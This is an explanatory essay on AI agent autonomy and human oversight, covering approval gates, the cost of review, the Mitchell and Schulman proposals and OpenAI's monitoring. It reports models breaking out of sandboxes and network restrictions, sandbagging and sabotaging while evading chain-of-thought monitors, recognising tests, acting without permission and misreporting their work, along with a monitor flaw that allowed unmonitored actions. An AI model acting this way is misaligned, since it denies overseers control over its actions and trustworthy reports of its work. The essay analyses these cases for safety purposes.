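### The case for more autonomy

A reviewer is worth having only if there are errors to catch. In Rajasekaran's experiments, an evaluator that had found important faults in one model's work was no longer worth using on many of the same tasks when a newer model did them. Human reviewers could become unnecessary in the same way.

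Agents also work for longer than anyone can follow. An agent that acts once every ten seconds for seven hours takes 2,520 actions. A person who spent 20 seconds checking each action would need 14 hours, and if the agent waited for each check, the seven-hour job would take 21 hours.

In 2025 Karpathy recommended keeping AI on a leash because a person had to verify its work. By 2026 he had concluded that where an objective measure of success exists, "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck". The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* describes how he reached this conclusion. He spent months tuning the training of GPT-2, an early language model, and then let an agent work on it for one night. The agent found adjustments he had missed, including some that affected one another.

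The two positions are consistent, because a program can verify a measurable result. However, Karpathy doesn't expect models' gains in coding and other easily checked work to carry over smoothly to less measurable tasks, and says that "anything that feels softer is, like, worse". In the shop, a program can check a refund against the ledger but can't reliably judge whether an apology will calm an angry customer.

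Even an objective measure covers only the result. The OpenAI model that broke out of its sandbox to post its work was doing a task much like Karpathy's, with a clear score for success, but the score did not reflect the breakout. Someone who leaves the loop because the result is measurable still needs a way to monitor how the agent achieves it.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI want people to be able to trust agents like Codex with the same permissions as employees. "We do not live in that future today," they wrote in April 2026, but they added that it might arrive as soon as late 2026. In November, OpenAI described a partial version, in which its staff can give internal models access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure. The company acknowledges that this raises the risk, and at this stage it relies more heavily on live monitoring, system safeguards and the model's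 own alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people want.

The comparison with employees has limits. A shop owner trusts a new bookkeeper partly because the owner could dismiss or sue her. The bookkeeper also makes her mistakes one at a time, while a thousand copies of an agent can make the same mistake in the same hour.

### How fewer errors can justify more review

Rare errors are harder for a bored reviewer to notice and harder to measure, so the shop has to check more refunds to prove that it can safely stop reviewing a better agent's work. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of refunds are wrong, it needs to check a random sample of about 300 and find no errors. To be as confident that fewer than 0.1% are wrong, it needs an error-free sample of about 3,000. At four minutes per refund, that takes 200 hours instead of 20.

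Separately, giving a model more power makes review more valuable, because the possible loss is larger. Suppose the shop replaces its agent with one that makes a tenth as many errors and lets the new one pay suppliers as well as refund customers.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an action is harmful (p) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Loss from a harmful action (L) | $100 | $10,000 |
| Expected loss per action | $1.00 | $10.00 |
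| Saved by a reviewer who catches 60% | $0.60 | $6.00 |
| Saved by a reviewer who catches 14% | $0.14 | $1.40 |

If a review costs $3, only the new agent's actions are worth reviewing, and only if the reviewer pays attention. But if the shop had limited the new agent to $100 refunds, the expected loss would have fallen to ten cents per action. Whether a better model needs less supervision therefore depends partly on what its owner lets it do.

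People also need someone to hold responsible. If an agent wrongly closes a customer's account for fraud, the customer needs to reach a person who can reverse the decision and answer for it. A manager who can't refuse the agent's proposals, or has no time to read them, is responsible in name only.

### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues (2025), makes the broadest case for keeping people in charge. All four worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into 17 months later.

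Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level, the model chooses between paths that a developer has written. At the third, it chooses which functions to run, and at the fourth, it decides whether to continue to another step. At the top level, it writes and runs new code. They call such a system fully autonomous if it can do this beyond limits set in advance.

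Mitchell and colleagues then considered how autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, using research, news reports, industry surveys and companies' descriptions of their products. More autonomy could make an agent more helpful and efficient, but the risks to safety, security and privacy rose with each level of autonomy. Developers can write guardrails only for behaviour they foresee, while an agent that writes its own code can keep creating processes that those guardrails don't cover. People are also more likely to trust a system's mistakes if it is usually right. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit from full autonomy and many foreseeable harms.

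Their most striking example is from 1980, when American computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and recognised the false alarm. This strongly supports giving a person independent evidence and the authority to refuse, but it offers less support for an approval screen that shows only the agent's proposed action.

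The paper analyzes possible harms but doesn't measure how often they occur. Its boundary for full autonomy is also unclear. Codex seems to belong at the top level because it writes and runs new code, but it doesn't meet the full definition because its sandbox sets limits in advance. The same is true of most commercial agents, and Mitchell and colleagues accept that systems under some human control can be worth their risks.

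They also answer people who want full autonomy because highly capable AI could help with climate change or hunger, or compensate for human irrationality. They argue that people should keep some control even then.

A stronger reply is that formal human control can leave people with less protection. Trębacz and colleagues, who were not writing about Mitchell's paper, report that constant approval requests drive users to Codex's full-access mode, in which the sandbox enforces nothing. Their automatic gate interrupts users much less often and leaves the sandbox on. Anthropic's test also supports this reply, since its gate stopped far more dangerous commands than people did.

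This is a good reply to the demand that a person approve every action. It doesn't refute Mitchell and colleagues' central claim, that people must be able to override the system. Codex users can still do that after turning on the automatic gate.

### Schulman's leash

In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposed another way to keep control. He assumed that AI systems would basically do what people intended and would become better than people at almost every job. Companies would then have strong reasons to let AI make their decisions, because it would think faster and be easier to manage than staff. Armies and governments might face the same pressure. People could lose control of their institutions even if no system disobeyed them.

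Schulman proposes that the systems limit themselves. Before a consequential action, such as a large transaction or firing someone, the AI would have to get approval from a person who understands the reasons, benefits and drawbacks. The AI might need to teach that person the background and even quiz them. Schulman calls this a leash, though he admits the word doesn't quite fit a limit that the model enforces on itself. He thinks developers could start now by having assistants ask before spending money or giving a website someone's password, which would also help against phishing.

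The quiz addresses the main weakness of approval requests, which is that people click without reading, but it takes time. If a company's AI made 20 consequential decisions a day and needed half an hour to explain each, a manager would spend ten hours a day learning about them. A competitor without the rule could act at once. Schulman expects a lot of pressure to drop the leash because it slows things down.

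He considers regulation a more serious problem. He expects that once regulators decide which actions need a person, workers in every occupation will lobby for protection, and society could lose many of AI's benefits. His example is the New York subway, which he says still has conductors because their union lobbied to keep them. He called the whole idea "deeply flawed in its own ways".

The AI would also write the explanation that it then quizzed the manager on. Anthropic hides an agent's explanations from its approval gate because they might lead the gate to approve a bad action, and an explanation could have the same effect on a manager. Having a separate verifier write the quiz would help. But the check works only as long as the model chooses to ask the manager, so it is a poor safeguard against a model that doesn't behave as intended.

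### Competence, intentions and checking

People debating autonomy mix up three questions: whether a model is competent, whether people can trust its intentions, and whether anyone can check its work. "Intentions" here is shorthand for how the model tends to behave when a limit gets in the way of its goal.

In the refund job, a competent agent identifies duplicate charges. If the executor blocks a $900 refund, the agent's intentions affect whether it reports the problem or splits the refund into ten smaller ones. Checking the agent's work depends on whether the ledger and the logs show what it did.

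A good answer to one question doesn't settle the others. An agent that never misreads a charge might still split the refund. An agent that always asks before exceeding a limit might still mistake subscription renewals for duplicate charges. And if a competent, honest agent advises the shop to close its warehouse, it may be years before anyone knows whether the advice was right.

Good checks can make up for a lack of trust in a model, but only for what they cover. A proof checker can confirm a proof by a model that nobody trusts, but it won't reveal whether the model copied a password while writing the proof.

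Karpathy's rule is mostly about checking results, while Schulman assumes good intentions and asks how people would stay in charge. Giving an agent an employee's permissions requires confidence in both its competence and its intentions, and a way to find out if that confidence was misplaced. OpenAI's models in the autumn of 2026 show that one can improve while the other gets worse.

### GPT-6 Astra: better behaved and harder to monitor

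OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as more capable and better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI also found it better at staying within what the user had permitted it to do.

But Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read both a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while it works. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed.

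The fall in flags is therefore harder to interpret. If a monitor caught 80% of one model's bad sessions and 40% of another's, the second would get half as many flags even if both misbehaved equally often. Tests of competence are also less reliable for a model that can hide poor effort, because they measure its ability only when it is trying.

OpenAI stresses that the evasion occurred mainly in tests where it had asked the model to evade. It also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Without such hiding, a model that needs to reason at length would have to do so where a monitor can read it, so OpenAI thinks the risk may be largely limited to simpler tasks. The lack of any sign is reassuring but not conclusive, since well-hidden reasoning would also leave no obvious sign.

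Outside tests complicate the claim of better alignment. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found signs that Astra recognised it was being tested in 41.1% of samples when it reasoned at length. If it behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to attack a simulated software supply chain without authorisation. A model that stays within its scope more often than another in some tests can evidently do so less often in others.

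Forkast reports that monitors that saw only a model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, which favours checking actions. Gates that judge mainly the proposed command, such as Anthropic's auto mode, should therefore be less affected when written reasoning becomes less informative. But reasoning can reveal a plan before the model carries it out, whereas a monitor that sees only actions may not recognise the harm until several have run. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, has warned that reasoning could become impossible to monitor if future models do much more of it without writing it down.

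OpenAI gave this better-behaved model more supervision. It extended monitoring for misbehaviour to every outside use in which Astra can call tools, although it says this takes significant computing power. Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capability, so a single serious failure could do more damage than before.

### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. The model had become better at complex tasks but worse at keeping to its limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. In internal tests, it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or inaccurately described what it had done.

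Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it reported its work. It had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, which means stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it is difficult to balance keeping an agent within its scope with letting it push through obstacles.

That balance suggests why a competent agent can still be untrustworthy. Trębacz and colleagues had warned that training an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. When a refund agent finds a customer's account locked, such training could encourage it to try another legitimate route, which the shop would welcome, but also to reset the customer's password, which the shop would not want.

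The tests also show a weakness in Schulman's leash, which fails if the model doesn't ask for permission. If the model also misreports its work, people may not notice the failure. The shop would need an executor that holds the payment whether or not the agent asks for permission, and a log that the agent doesn't write.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) summarises its safety report, in which OpenAI says the model fails to mention obstacles when reporting on its work more often than GPT-6 Astra did. It also showed more signs of recognising tests. OpenAI says it is investigating the omissions. They resemble one of the faults that had stopped the previous release, so the company must have judged them less serious or trusted its other safeguards more.

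### A stop that doesn't depend on the model

One of those safeguards is Control Room, which OpenAI announced a week before the release. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every research job gets an ID number and needs an approved safety case, which is a structured argument that the job is safe enough to run. Whenever the job needs more output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitor or a person has ended the job, Control Room refuses, and the output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, it refuses every job.

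This gives people the power to refuse that Mitchell and colleagues call for, and it works whatever the model's intentions, but someone still has to decide to use it. On 20 September, during training, an OpenAI model got past a network restriction and reached the internet. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Mint reports that the run stopped about two and a half hours after the alert. A faster switch would not reduce any time people spent deciding whether to stop the run.

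The monitors have weaknesses too. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. Under an agreement announced in November, METR will assess OpenAI's alignment work and its monitoring separately, which should make poor results on one harder to overlook when the other does well.

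### Should capability wait for monitoring?

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers limit how far AI surpasses people. Each time a model reached an agreed level of capability, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The first test would focus on monitoring because, according to OpenAI, models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

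OpenAI would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each next token)

A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, but labs can compare them only if they test on the same text and count tokens the same way. Perplexity is at best a measure of competence, so regulators can use it to decide when to ask about monitoring, but not to predict the answer.

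A model could also be easy to monitor and still overstep its limits often, so passing the first test would make bad behaviour easier to find without making the model trustworthy. OpenAI argues more broadly that good intentions aren't enough, because even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Schulman reached a similar conclusion from the economics of delegation.

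The proposal is also meant to address the competitive pressure he described. OpenAI says its September pause in training and testing its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost", and that it didn't know whether other labs followed comparable standards. If every lab had to meet the same test, a cautious lab would lose less by waiting. But OpenAI hasn't specified how good monitoring must be to pass, and a lab that ignored the standard could still gain an advantage unless outsiders could inspect its models.
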